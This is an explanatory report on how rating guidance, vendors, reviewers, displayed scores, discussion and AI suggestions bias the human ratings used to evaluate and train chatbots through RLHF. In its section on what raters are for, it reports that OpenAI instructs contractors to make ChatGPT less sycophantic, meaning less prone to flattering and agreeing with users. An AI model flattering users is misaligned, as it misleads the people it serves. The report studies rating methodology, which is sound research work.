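# Social and organisational influences on human raters' judgments of model outputs

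## How model outputs are rated and when an influence counts as bias

AI companies pay people to judge what their models produce. A rater reads a user's request and one or more answers from a chatbot, then scores each answer or picks the best. Developers use these judgments to evaluate models and to train them, most famously through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters may be employees, contractors or crowd workers. Researchers also call them annotators or labellers.

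Raters' employers write rules for them, supervisors check their answers, colleagues sometimes discuss hard cases with them, and the introduction to the task gives them some information about the system. Any of these can change a score, and whether the change is an error depends on what the organiser wants the score to measure.

### One rating, from prompt to model

A recent example is Project Lily, an OpenAI programme that *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) described from leaked internal documents. A contractor opens a real ChatGPT prompt after a filter has tried to remove names and other personal details. According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, the contractor writes one sentence on what the user wanted, compares four answers, and notes at least three points on which they match or miss the behaviour OpenAI expects. The contractor then scores each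 answer from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve) and justifies the choice in writing.

Many projects show raters two answers and ask only which is better. The recorded choice is called a preference label. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this format for a dataset released by the chip company NVIDIA. Raters saw a conversation and two candidate answers, chose a value from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and gave a reason of 10 to 50 words. Three to five people rated each item independently, and the researchers averaged the three ratings that were closest together. If five raters gave +2, +2, +1, −1 and −2, the researchers would drop the two ratings that favoured the first answer and record the item as +2, the rounded average of the other three. They discarded any item whose closest three ratings spanned more than two points.

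Inter-rater agreement is how often raters give the same answer, often corrected for chance. Two raters who pick the same chatbot answer on 80 of 100 prompts have a raw agreement of 80%. In the NVIDIA data, the corrected figure was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues credit this partly to the filtering, so the figure measures agreement among the ratings that were kept and is weak evidence of how much raters agreed before filtering.

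A reviewer may check a rating before it is used. In training, developers usually use the ratings to train a reward model, which predicts which output raters would prefer, and then use the reward model to train another model. If raters mostly choose chatbot answers that open with the conclusion, the reward model will score such answers higher and the chatbot will produce more of them. Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the ratings. In evaluation, the ratings measure how well a model performs and are not used to train it. Google told the technology site Engadget that its raters' scores do not directly affect its algorithms but, in aggregate, help measure how well its systems work (*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*).

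### Who sees what, and who can change it

The AI laboratory makes most of the decisions, and does so before any rater starts. It picks the prompts, generates the candidate answers and decides how to combine the ratings. It also writes the guidance, the standing rules on how to rate, including their examples and revisions. One such rule might be to prefer a chatbot answer that asks a clarifying question over one that guesses. A briefing is what raters are told about the system, its source or the purpose of the study before they begin a task, for instance that both answers come from the company's newest chatbot.

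The choice of candidate answers limits which preferences a rater can express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected answers to everyday prompts from 21 language models, in sets of four. In 60 to 80% of cases, the set had no answer leaning towards traditional values, or none leaning towards economic and physical security. A rater who would have preferred such an answer could not record that preference.

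A laboratory can also change the rules while rating is under way. According to Engadget, in December 2024 Google stopped letting raters at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic skip prompts outside their expertise and had them rate the parts they understood.

The staffing vendor recruits, trains, pays and dismisses raters, and it may influence their scores without changing the guidance. For the NVIDIA dataset, the vendor Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and programming items, and the vendor Translated managed those for multilingual items. Scores from Scale AI's raters clustered at "better" for one response or the other, while scores from Translated's raters clustered near a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might explicitly or implicitly train raters to make stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers to them differed less. The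 programming prompts came from the same public collection as the multilingual ones but still showed the Scale AI pattern. This only weakly supports the vendor explanation, because programming questions may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply.

A team lead often works between the vendor and the raters. By passing on changes and answering questions, the lead can alter how raters apply a rule while its text stays the same. Fortune (2025) describes one such lead on a team of Google AI "super-raters" at GlobalLogic. He said the firm introduced a "social spaces" policy after he circulated a union survey about pay and working conditions. The dispute was not about scores, but rules about where raters may talk also affect how easily they can share their views of hard cases.

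Reviewers see the finished work and write feedback on it. On OpenAI projects, they also look for signs that a contractor used AI to do the rating, for which the contractor can be fired. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that reviewers' instructions forbid them to tell the contractor what made them suspicious. Raters therefore work knowing that someone is checking for AI use, without knowing all the signs that reviewers look for.

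Raters have the narrowest view, since they see only the prompt, the answers, the rules and whatever else the interface displays. Someone else decides the order in which these appear. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle personal information, raters saw an AI-written comparison of the two answers only after they had submitted their labels, preference and explanation. One reason for such caution is a controlled experiment, described in Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given*, in which crowd workers who saw an AI model's suggestion moved towards it and grew more confident, but worked no faster. They were doing subjective labelling tasks, so the result applies to comparisons of chatbot answers only by analogy.

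### Influence from other people

Social influence is a change in a rating caused by other people's judgments or presence. For example, a rater who gave a chatbot answer 5 out of 7 might lower the score to 3 after seeing that two colleagues gave it 2.

Social psychologists distinguish two reasons for such a move, although the dataset records the same score for both. In informational influence, people follow others because they take others' judgment as evidence of the right answer. Here, the rater would assume that the colleagues had spotted a factual mistake in the chatbot's reply. In normative influence, people follow others to gain approval or avoid a penalty. The rater would still think the reply deserves a 5 but enter a 3 to stay out of trouble at the next review.

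Ordinary rating procedures can include discussions in which a rater may give way because they have learned something about the answer, or just because they want to get on with the next one. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on reward models for Chinese, two raters judged each prompt independently and had to reach 90% agreement. They discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus based on the guidelines "rather than personal judgment", and the hardest cases went through two other teams to the developers.

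### Bias relative to a target

The target of a rating is what the organiser wants it to measure, such as the rater's own preference, a fact about the output, or compliance with a rule. An influence is a bias when it moves ratings away from the target. For example, a discussion that leads a rater to set aside a personal preference is useful if the target is compliance with the guidelines, but it biases the rating if the target is that preference.

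Organisers often leave the target unstated. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) sets out three accounts of what raters are for. On the extension account, raters stand in for the system's designers and answer as the designers would if they had time to look at every case, so designers can overrule a rater they think is wrong. On the evidence account, raters give the designers independent evidence about a fact (is this medication dose correct?) or about what a community believes or prefers (would people here find this offensive?), and it is irrational for designers to ignore it. On the authority account, a group of raters has the standing to settle a question, and its verdict binds the designers because of who gave it. Coyne thinks a lone rater lacks this standing, which requires a random or representative group and most likely the designers' consent.

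Each account calls for a different way of running the work, as Coyne's recommendations show:

| What raters are for | Whom to recruit | How to check their labels | What to do with disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters | Treat it as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Compare raters with one another | Usually take a single verdict |
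| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Avoid both comparisons | Keep the proportions |
| Authority to decide | A random or representative group | Avoid both comparisons | Settle it by a rule that is fair; majority vote is a starting point |

Whether a chat channel for raters distorts their judgments depends on which account applies. When OpenAI built InstructGPT in 2022, its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they answered raters' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. This is extension, and the chat room supported it. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as the evidence account. Coyne argues that their channel for discussing hard cases diluted the raters' judgment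 with the researchers' own, though perhaps the work could not have run without it.

An employer might tell raters to mark down flattery. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* reports a similar case, in which OpenAI's materials direct contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flattering users and agreeing with them. Coyne leaves open whether sycophancy itself comes from confusion about the raters' role, but the three accounts can still be applied to the instruction. For example, a user might ask for comments on a business plan. Answer A calls the plan brilliant and then gives sound advice, while Answer B gives the same advice without the praise. The rater likes A better but chooses B because of the rule.

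On the extension account, this instruction is correct. The company wants a less effusive chatbot, so a rater who rewards warmth out of personal taste has made a mistake. Coyne thinks this account applies most naturally to style, because no fact settles the right tone and the designers have a legitimate interest in how their product talks. But if a zealous reviewer teaches a team to punish ordinary politeness, which the designers never objected to, the ratings can drift from the designers' judgment even though everyone believes they are following the rule. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that a Project Lily contractor complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Two raters working from different versions will disagree without either having misjudged the answer.

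If raters are there to give evidence about facts, they need to judge whether the plan really is brilliant. The rule helps when it reminds them that unearned praise misinforms the user. It distorts the ratings when the plan is in fact brilliant, or when raters who dislike the praise also lower the score for accuracy, even though both answers give the same advice. If the company instead wants to learn whether users enjoy praise, the rule ruins the measurement, because a rater who prefers A but records B is reporting the company's opinion as if it were the public's.

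The authority account is the strictest. Suppose a representative panel is to decide how warm a chatbot should be. An instruction to penalise warmth, given before the panel meets, takes that decision away from it. For this reason, Coyne calls the combination of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent". But if the panel first votes to penalise flattery, raters who later apply the rule are extending the panel's judgment, and the rule counts as proper instruction.

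Coyne allows that designers may want only to follow what the community thinks. Extending their judgment then means finding that out, and a rule that dictates the answer would defeat their aim. So even when a company regards its raters as stand-ins, one still has to ask what the company would want to know.

### Random error and shared bias

Raters also make mistakes that don't stem from other people's influence, such as misreading the prompt or clicking the wrong button. These errors vary in direction, so with enough raters they largely cancel out and the average is close to the target. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the conditions for this: raters share an understanding of what they are evaluating, their views are stable, and the task records those views without systematic distortion.

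A shared bias pushes many raters' judgments in the same direction. If ten members of a team have all learned to treat politeness as flattery, all ten will mark down the same polite answers, and so will an eleventh from that team. Adding such raters makes the average steadier but no more accurate, so agreement among raters doesn't show that their ratings are right. The Hindustan Times piece describes a hypothetical chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. Five reviewers who follow a rule that rewards accuracy and ignores omissions will all pass the answer, and a citizen who relies on it may miss the deadline.

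Vague instructions can produce either kind of error. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. The raters' scores will then scatter. But Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that unclear instructions can also introduce systematic bias. One way this could happen is if raters who are unsure what "helpful" means turn to the same colleague or chat channel and all adopt the same interpretation.

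One contract rater admitted to 404 Media that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. Random choices add noise to the ratings but do not bias them. Deliberately bad choices do bias them, and although other raters can outvote one person who makes such choices, they could not do so if resentment of the employer spread through a whole team.

Some evidence suggests that errors in real rating data lean in a particular direction. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters whose answers were least consistent from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The shift in the averages is stronger evidence than the flipped verdicts, because close votes can flip by chance. If the inconsistent raters had been making purely random errors around the same target,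 removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged. The analysis does not show that social pressure caused the shift, and the remaining raters may have held different views from those removed. Distinguishing a shared bias from a sincere difference of opinion requires a comparison from outside the group, such as ratings from people who never saw the rule or, where one exists, a fact to check against.

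## Seeing other people's scores

Raters who see each other's scores can end up making the same error even if they don't follow a common rule. A rating tool might show the average so far beside a chatbot answer, or a reviewer might open an item that already displays a colleague's score. The next rater reads the answer with that number in mind and enters a score between it and their own view. This changes the average that the following rater sees.

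### How one score pulls the next

A simple model treats each reported score as a weighted average:

reported score = (1 − w) × own score + w × mean of the scores shown

The rater's own score is the one they would have entered without seeing anyone else's. The weight w ranges from 0, for a rater who ignores the displayed score, to 1, for a rater who copies it.

Suppose five people rate one chatbot answer from 1 to 7, each sees the mean of the earlier scores, and w is 0.4. The first rater gives the answer a 7. The other four privately think it deserves a 4. The second rater reports 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.2. The third rater sees the new mean, 6.1, and reports 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 6.1 = 4.84. The table continues the calculation without rounding, though a real tool would probably round the scores.

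| Rater | Own score | Mean shown | Reported score | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 6.1 | 4.84 | 5.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.68 | 4.67 | 5.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 5.43 | 4.57 | 5.26 |

The final mean is about 5.26. If all five had rated independently, it would have been 4.6.

The first rater's opinion makes up 42% of the final mean and the fifth rater's only 12%, whereas each would count for 20% if they had rated independently. If everyone's own scores are equally noisy, the five ratings carry about as much information as 3.8 independent ones. The gap between the highest and lowest scores also shrinks from 3 points to 2.4, so a check on inter-rater agreement would show higher agreement even though the ratings carry less information.

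Adding raters brings the mean closer to 4, but slowly. If another 95 people who also think the answer deserves a 4 rated it in turn, the mean would fall to 4.21, compared with 4.03 if the ratings were independent.

The model doesn't explain why a rater moves. A rater who takes the earlier 7 as evidence of quality can have the same w as one who is afraid to stand out.

### When it is rational to ignore one's own view

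In the averaging model, every rater still adds some information as long as w is below 1. Two economics papers from 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, describe a more extreme case, the information cascade. In a cascade, people see what others chose but not why, and eventually it makes sense for them to follow the others whatever their own judgment. From then on, their choices add no new information.

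For example, raters might decide one after another which of two chatbot answers, A or B, is factually correct. Each rater checks the facts alone, with a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict, and can see the earlier verdicts. The first two raters pick A. The third rater's own check favours B, but all three raters are equally reliable and two checks for A outweigh one for B, so the third rater picks A. This is reasonable, since A now has a 70% chance of being correct. The fourth rater knows that the third would have picked A whatever the check had shown, and so learns nothing from the third vote. The fourth rater and everyone who comes later are therefore in the same position as the third was.

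If raters trust their own check whenever the evidence is tied, a cascade settles on the wrong answer about 16% of the time, however many people take part. A majority of 21 independent raters would be wrong less than 3% of the time. Each rater in the cascade has done the best they could on that item, but the organiser has paid for 21 checks and received evidence from only the first few.

Cascades depend on choices revealing little of the evidence behind them. A preference label that records only "A" or "B" doesn't show how sure the rater was, while a finer score or a written reason reveals some of the rater's own evidence. Because a cascade rests on only a few people's evidence, one trusted check of the fact can break it.

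### What people did when they saw scores

Eickhoff (2018), in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowd workers whether documents were relevant to a search topic and showed some of them how many previous users had chosen each option. In the first test, Eickhoff made up these counts, which ranged from 0 to 10 "relevant" votes out of 10. The test used 300 pairs of topics and documents, half of them relevant. Workers chose "relevant" more often when they saw more "relevant" votes, whether or not the document was relevant. Counts of 4 to 6 had little effect, and high counts increased "relevant" judgments somewhat more than low counts reduced them.

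Eickhoff then displayed the real votes. Accuracy, measured against labels from experts at the US standards institute NIST, fell from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers followed early wrong votes. In a larger run with 4,500 pairs from nine test sets, accuracy was 79% for workers who saw no votes and 69% for those who did. The loss was statistically significant in six of the nine sets. In two medical sets it was only about one percentage point, but workers who saw no votes also did poorly on those sets. These results matter more for rating projects than those with invented votes, because a project can cause the same loss just by showing raters the actual votes so far.

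Relevance ratings can be compared with an expert's answer, but many ratings concern taste. In *The Effects of Ex Ante Informational Social Influence on Web Interface Design*, Soper recruited 855 web users through online advertising to rate three web page designs. Each person rated one aspect of the designs' attractiveness, such as the use of fonts, from 1 to 7. Soper randomly assigned 150 people to a baseline group that saw only the designs. Before rating, everyone else also saw a false average, set so low that only about 5% of uninfluenced ratings would fall below it. For the fonts on one design, the baseline average was 5.70 and the displayed average was 3.53.

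The groups that saw a false average rated about 6 to 10% lower than the baseline group. If these percentages refer to the seven-point scale, ratings moved by around half a point toward a displayed average about two points away, so w was very roughly a quarter. Soper displayed only low averages, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

*The Influence of Social Information and Presentation Interface on Aesthetic Evaluations* (Urano, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Princeton and the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, traced the influence of earlier ratings through transmission chains, in which each person's ratings affect what the next person sees. Across four versions of the experiment, 174 people gave one to five stars to 100 abstract paintings. Each chain had 20 raters, who saw the average of the earlier ratings, rounded to whole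 stars, in one condition and no ratings in the control condition.

When the paintings appeared one at a time in random order, the correlation between a new rating and the earlier average was 0.31 with the display and 0.04 without it. The display also raised the correlation in the three other layouts, which grouped the paintings, sorted them by rating, or did both. The difference was smallest when ten unsorted paintings appeared together, with correlations of 0.31 with the display and 0.24 without it. People seem to agree more when they can compare items side by side, even without seeing each other's ratings, so some of the agreement in such a layout does not come from social influence.

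In the first layout, seven of the 21 people who saw ratings said they had ignored them completely. Their scores followed the displayed average about as closely as everyone else's. Asking raters whether they were influenced is therefore a poor way to find out.

Urano and colleagues fitted the averaging formula to their data and found a w of 0.54 to 0.56. They had to estimate people's own scores from the control group, so this figure is for the group as a whole and doesn't measure how far any one person moved. It is about twice the rough figure from Soper's experiment, but the two calculations differ so much that the gap is only weak evidence that people conform more when rating paintings than when rating web pages.

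All these participants knew they were in a study or a paid task. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a large randomised experiment on a working social news site, manipulating early ratings and tracking how later users voted. A positive manipulation made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25%. After a negative manipulation, users tended to correct the rating. Taylor (2013) summarises the work in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* and describes ratings as path-dependent, meaning that the final result depends on which ratings happen to come first.

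The field experiment is good evidence that an early rating can have a lasting effect on later ones, but the 25% would be a bad estimate for paid raters. Part of it arose because manipulated ratings drew more people to vote, on a site where users already tended to vote upwards. Paid raters have to score whatever item comes next, so that part of the effect should disappear. Low scores can still sway raters, since people in Soper's and Eickhoff's experiments followed them, even though the site's users resisted negative ratings. Perhaps news readers saw a low rating as unfair to another user and wanted to correct it.

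Participants in these four experiments judged documents, web pages, paintings and posts. No one appears to have published a randomised experiment in which raters of language-model outputs see their peers' scores, so any value of w for those raters is a guess.

### Other people, or just a number

A rater who sees a colleague's score sees both an opinion and a number. People tend to stay close to the first information they meet, even when it is irrelevant, which psychologists call anchoring. Soper asks whether anchoring alone might explain the shift in the web page ratings. If it does, a default position on a rating slider could distort ratings as much as a colleague's score.

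One test in Eickhoff's study involved no peers. Workers first guessed whether a document was relevant from its age, its length and a random number with a meaningless name. They then saw the document and could change their answer. Their final accuracy was 67%, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. In the larger run, this procedure lowered accuracy to 63%, below the 69% for workers who saw real votes. So a starting point can seriously reduce accuracy without any social influence. However, these workers had committed to a guess, which may influence people more strongly than a number they have only seen.

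The closest evidence on model outputs comes from *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh, 2020). In that study, 77 crowd workers scored the readability and coherence of replies from three chatbots trained on Reddit conversations, far weaker systems than today's. Workers could enter any number, and some also saw a reference reply with a value of 100 for both qualities. The reference raised the average score from 58.92 to 72.94 when both questions were on one screen, and from 61.25 to 69.02 when each question had its own screen.

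In most cases, the reference also made workers more consistent with each other. With both questions on one screen, consistency in the readability ratings rose from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. With separate screens, it rose from 0.15 to 0.73 for coherence but fell from 0.87 to 0.84 for readability. An organiser who looked only at these figures would probably conclude that the reference had improved the ratings.

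It may have done so. On a scale with no top, workers without a reference had to invent their own units, while workers given one learned from its value of 100 how high to score a good reply. They saw the reference text and its value together, so, as Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show which caused the effect. It shows that a displayed number can shift ratings of chatbot replies, but it is weaker evidence that the shifted ratings were wrong.

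If people responded only to the number, it shouldn't matter whose opinion it was. Soper told some people that the false average came from "other people" and told others that it came from people of their own gender, age, or both. Ratings fell by 7.5% for "other people", 6.3% for the same gender, 8.3% for the same age and 10.3% for both. The drop was largest when both matched, which suggests that people follow those who resemble them, but the same-gender drop was smaller than the drop for "other people". Soper's comparison between the groups also counts each person's three ratings as separate observations, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

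*Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, 2020) provides a better test because workers saw no vote count that could act as an anchor. About 1,170 crowd workers chose the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contains. Raters make the same kind of choice when they give preference labels, although these questions had correct answers. Workers chose the first answer 52% of the time when neither answer was labelled, and 59% of the time when the screen described the first as the most popular. The experimenters picked the answer to label "most popular" at random but always listed it first, so the seven-point rise may partly come from the label and the position reinforcing each other.

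Reading other people's reasons can also change judgments. Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information on social media*, asked 300 people to choose one of four descriptions for each of ten inkblots. Two weeks later, 242 of them chose again, some after reading anonymous comments in favour of one description. Compared with people who simply repeated the task, those who read the comments had 2.4 times the odds of choosing that description when it had been the most popular and 4.3 times the odds when it had been the second most popular. People who had been confident in their first choice were swayed less. The participants couldn't talk to each other and earned nothing by conforming, so they probably treated the comments as information.

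These experiments suggest that both anchoring and social influence affect people's scores, but nobody has measured their relative effects on chatbot ratings. An organiser who wants independent scores should therefore hide default values and popularity labels as well as colleagues' scores.

### Suggestions from an AI

An AI model's suggestion can affect a rater in much the same way as another person's judgment, though it falls outside social influence as defined here. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report what appears to be the experiment behind the Hindustan Times account mentioned earlier, so the two should not count as separate evidence. They paid 410 crowd workers to label quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and COVID-19 vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quote, choosing from 20 labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism".

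Among workers who saw no suggestions, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. Among those who saw GPT-4's suggestions, the majority chose 81 to 87%, depending on the presentation. One version called them "Suggested tags", another "Suggested tags from AI", and a third highlighted them in the form in advance. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful in all three versions, including the one that said they came from AI. All five workers agreed with a GPT-4 label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% when the form highlighted them.

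The change was large enough to alter a researcher's conclusions about the conversations. Without suggestions, the majority found only four quotes in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when GPT-4 provided text suggestions.

Unlike the reference value in the chatbot experiment, GPT-4's suggestions were about the item the worker was judging, so a worker could reasonably treat them as evidence. Some of them may have been better than the worker's first idea. The quotes had no expert labels to check this against, and the unaided workers often disagreed with each other. So the shift towards GPT-4's suggestions doesn't by itself show that the labels got worse.

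The problem is clearer when the same labels are used to evaluate the model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the right labels and adds fewer wrong ones. The same GPT-4 answers scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose slightly more, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers had seen Llama's suggestions. A company might likewise show raters an AI judge's verdict on two chatbot answers and then use the raters' preferences to test the judge. The experiment was about labelling quotes, but it gives good reason to distrust such a test.

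### Right on average and still wrong

In the worked example, the first rater was too generous. On another item the first rater might be too harsh, and the display would then pull the mean down. Knyazev and Oosterhuis (2022) prove in *The Bandwagon Effect* that, under certain conditions, these errors cancel exactly across many repetitions.

Their model concerns ratings that are either "like" or "dislike". Let p be the share of people who would like an item if they knew nothing of others' opinions. The first rater likes it with probability p. For each later rater n, the probability is

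λₙ × p + (1 − λₙ) × mean of the earlier ratings

where λₙ is the weight on the rater's own view, equal to 1 − w in the averaging model. The first rating has an expected value of p. The second mixes p with something whose expected value is p, so its expected value is also p, and the same holds for every later rating. The mean is therefore unbiased in the statistical sense, because over many repetitions it neither overestimates nor underestimates p.

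However, an organiser has only one run of ratings for each item, and needs the mean of that run to approach p as more ratings arrive, a property statisticians call consistency. Suppose 40% of people would approve of a chatbot answer, and everyone after the first rater copies the first rating. The item gets 100% approval in 40% of runs and 0% in the other 60%. The average over all runs is 40%, but the mean of a single run never approaches 40%.

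Whether the mean converges depends on how λₙ changes as ratings accumulate. λₙ may fall, since people tend to follow a large group more than a small one. Xie and Zhong showed earlier that the mean eventually converges on p if λₙ always stays above some fixed positive value. Knyazev and Oosterhuis add that the mean can't converge if the squares of all the λₙ add up to a finite number. This happens when the nth rater gives their own view a weight of 1/n (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on), because the squares then add up to about 1.64. Knyazev and Oosterhuis don't show that an infinite sum is always enough for convergence.

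Even when the mean converges, it may do so too slowly to be useful. In their simulations with p = 0.4, fewer than 300 independent ratings were enough to estimate the truth to within 0.05 with 90% confidence. When the weight on people's own views fell gradually to 0.6, as in the worked example, the same precision took more than 1,000 ratings. When it fell to 0.1, a million ratings were not enough.

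Most preference datasets don't come close to such numbers. The NVIDIA dataset described earlier has three to five ratings per item, and at that size the practical concern is the first rater's influence. If a different person goes first each time, the errors vary from item to item, and a model trained on many items may average some of them out. If the same senior rater always goes first, that person's taste makes up 42% of every five-person mean in the worked example and biases every item in the same direction.

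The cancellation also fails if high displayed scores raise people's ratings more than low ones lower them, as happened on the news site, or if the organiser shows only some of the scores. Knyazev and Oosterhuis also mention the possibility that people who love an item are the first to rate it.

Showing raters other people's scores is likely to do the most harm when the outputs are close in quality. When Burghardt and colleagues simulated a system that ranked two answers by popularity, a clearly better answer eventually ranked first, but if the two were close in quality, a small early lead could keep the worse one in first place.

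### Rating first and revealing later

The obvious remedy is to collect each rater's score before showing them anyone else's. Soper recommends that organisations let people judge designs independently. Some AI projects, including *Cheems* and *PrivacyAlign*, already collect raters' own judgments first.

Eickhoff's anchoring test gives some support for this. Workers who saw the document first and the uninformative details afterwards were as accurate as workers who saw everything together. The tool should also lock the first score, because many people in the inkblot experiment changed their answers after reading comments, even though they had made up their own minds two weeks earlier. Overwriting the first answer would lose the independent judgment, so the tool should store any revision as a separate entry. The organiser can then use the first score to measure a rater's own preference. The revised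 score may be better for a factual question, especially if the rater has seen a colleague's reasons.

Organisers could instead show scores freely and correct for the influence later. In the worked example, the fifth rater reported 4.57 after seeing a mean of 5.43. Subtracting 0.4 × 5.43 and dividing by 0.6 recovers the private score of 4. But this works only if the organisers know w. With a mistaken w of 0.2, the same calculation gives 4.36. Knyazev and Oosterhuis simulated such corrections and found that they lost much of their benefit when the estimate of the influence was inaccurate. Estimating w for real raters is difficult, and methods such as "weight on advice" are described later.

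Hiding other people's scores removes information that may help an unsure rater judge better. Urano and colleagues calculated how much weight people should have given the displayed average if they had wanted only to reduce noise. This ideal weight rises as people's own ratings get noisier relative to the displayed average. It was between 0.60 and 0.69, while people seemed to use a weight of 0.54 to 0.56, which is too low by this standard.

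That standard suits someone who will use a single rating on its own. An organiser who averages five ratings already has the other four, so if raters have blended earlier ratings into their own, the average counts those earlier ratings more than once. The calculation also treats differences between people as noise around a common value, which makes little sense when the target is each rater's own taste. Hiding scores therefore has the greatest downside when only one person rates an item and the question has a correct answer. Burghardt and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing others' guesses helped people who were far off to improve. It could also help a rater who has missed a factual error in a chatbot's reply.

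Independent rating can also be more expensive. Raters will probably agree less often, so a project that discards items they disagree on will discard more of them and have to pay for replacements. Showing raters each other's scores afterwards and inviting revisions takes more paid time, and if raters then discuss their differences, the discussion introduces new pressures.

Seeing colleagues' scores for one item can also influence how a rater scores the next. A rater who learns that colleagues gave the first answer a 3 may score the second more harshly, even without having seen anyone else's score for it. Holding back all scores until the end of a batch prevents this, but a new rater who has misunderstood a rule may then apply it wrongly to the whole batch before anyone notices.

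## Discussion, review and pay for agreement

A rater who sees only a colleague's score has to guess the reason for it. In a conversation, the colleague can point to the sentence in the chatbot's answer that contains a mistake. But a conversation also reveals who disagrees, and if a supervisor is listening, the rater may worry about how disagreeing will look as well as which score is right.

### Calibration sessions

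In a calibration session, raters score the same items and compare results to align their standards. Suppose eight raters score a chatbot answer that explains a tax form correctly but ignores the user's question about the deadline. Six give it a 5 out of 7 and two give it a 2. The two point out that the guidance treats an unanswered question as a serious failure. The other six had missed this rule, so they lower their scores and apply it from then on.

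The session could also go badly. If the team lead opens by calling the answer "obviously a 5", the two low scorers may say nothing and try to match the lead's taste next time. The raters' scores move closer together in both versions, so an organiser who looks only at inter-rater agreement would call both a success.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), a Google study of whether sources support what language models write, describes such training in detail. The nine full-time raters were based in Hyderabad, India, had no background in linguistics and reported to a project manager. A rater first read a model's output without the source and said whether it was understandable. If it was, the rater then saw the source and judged whether it supported everything in the output. A news summary that changed even a small detail would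 fail.

The training started with a pilot of 50 to 100 items, in which raters had to justify every rating in writing. The researchers looked for common errors, told the raters what they had found and revised the instructions. Later they inspected a portion of the ratings and gave more feedback. The raters collected cases they found hard to judge, the researchers ruled on them, and recurring patterns went into the guidelines. Finally, the raters audited some of their own team's work.

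The written reasons were probably the most useful part. A rater who rejects a summary after misreading a pronoun needs different feedback from one who has forgotten a rule, although both enter "no". Every stage also encouraged the raters to adopt the researchers' reading of the task, which suits a project whose target is compliance with a definition. However, the five raters who judged each item had all received the same training, so a mistaken ruling by the researchers could have misled all of them.

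Rashkin and colleagues report moderate to high agreement. They had no comparison group that worked without feedback, so the study can't show how much the training contributed to that agreement or whether accuracy rose with it.

### Adjudication

In adjudication, a third rater, a senior colleague or a researcher settles a disagreement between raters. The adjudicator can check a fact that neither rater had time to look up, and explaining the ruling helps raters with the next similar case.

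Adjudication also gives one person a lot of influence. If two raters disagree on 20 of 100 chatbot answers and the same adjudicator settles all of them, that person decides a fifth of the dataset. These are also likely to be the answers on which people's preferences differ most.

Raters can learn to anticipate an adjudicator's rulings. If the adjudicator usually favours short answers, a rater who dislikes losing disputes may start choosing short answers. Fewer disputes then reach the adjudicator, and the raters appear to have become more skilled.

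### Reading the other side's reasons

Researchers have tested discussion mostly on labelling tasks with crowd workers, so the next three studies apply to ratings of model outputs only by analogy.

In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a place. Under the task's counterintuitive rules, holding national office in a country counted as living there, but working in a place did not. Workers answered, justified their answer in writing, and then read an argument from someone who had chosen the opposite answer. They could then keep or change their own. Workers never met or replied to each other.

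The 51 workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. The 116 who also wrote justifications and reconsidered their answers after reading opposing arguments were right 71% of the time. But they were already right 66% of the time before reading those arguments, so more than half of the gain may have come from having to explain their answers rather than from the arguments. Drapeau and colleagues say they can't fully separate these two causes, or rule out a difference between the workers in each version. If the gain came mostly from explaining, a rating project could get much of the benefit by asking raters for written reasons, without showing them a colleague's opinion.

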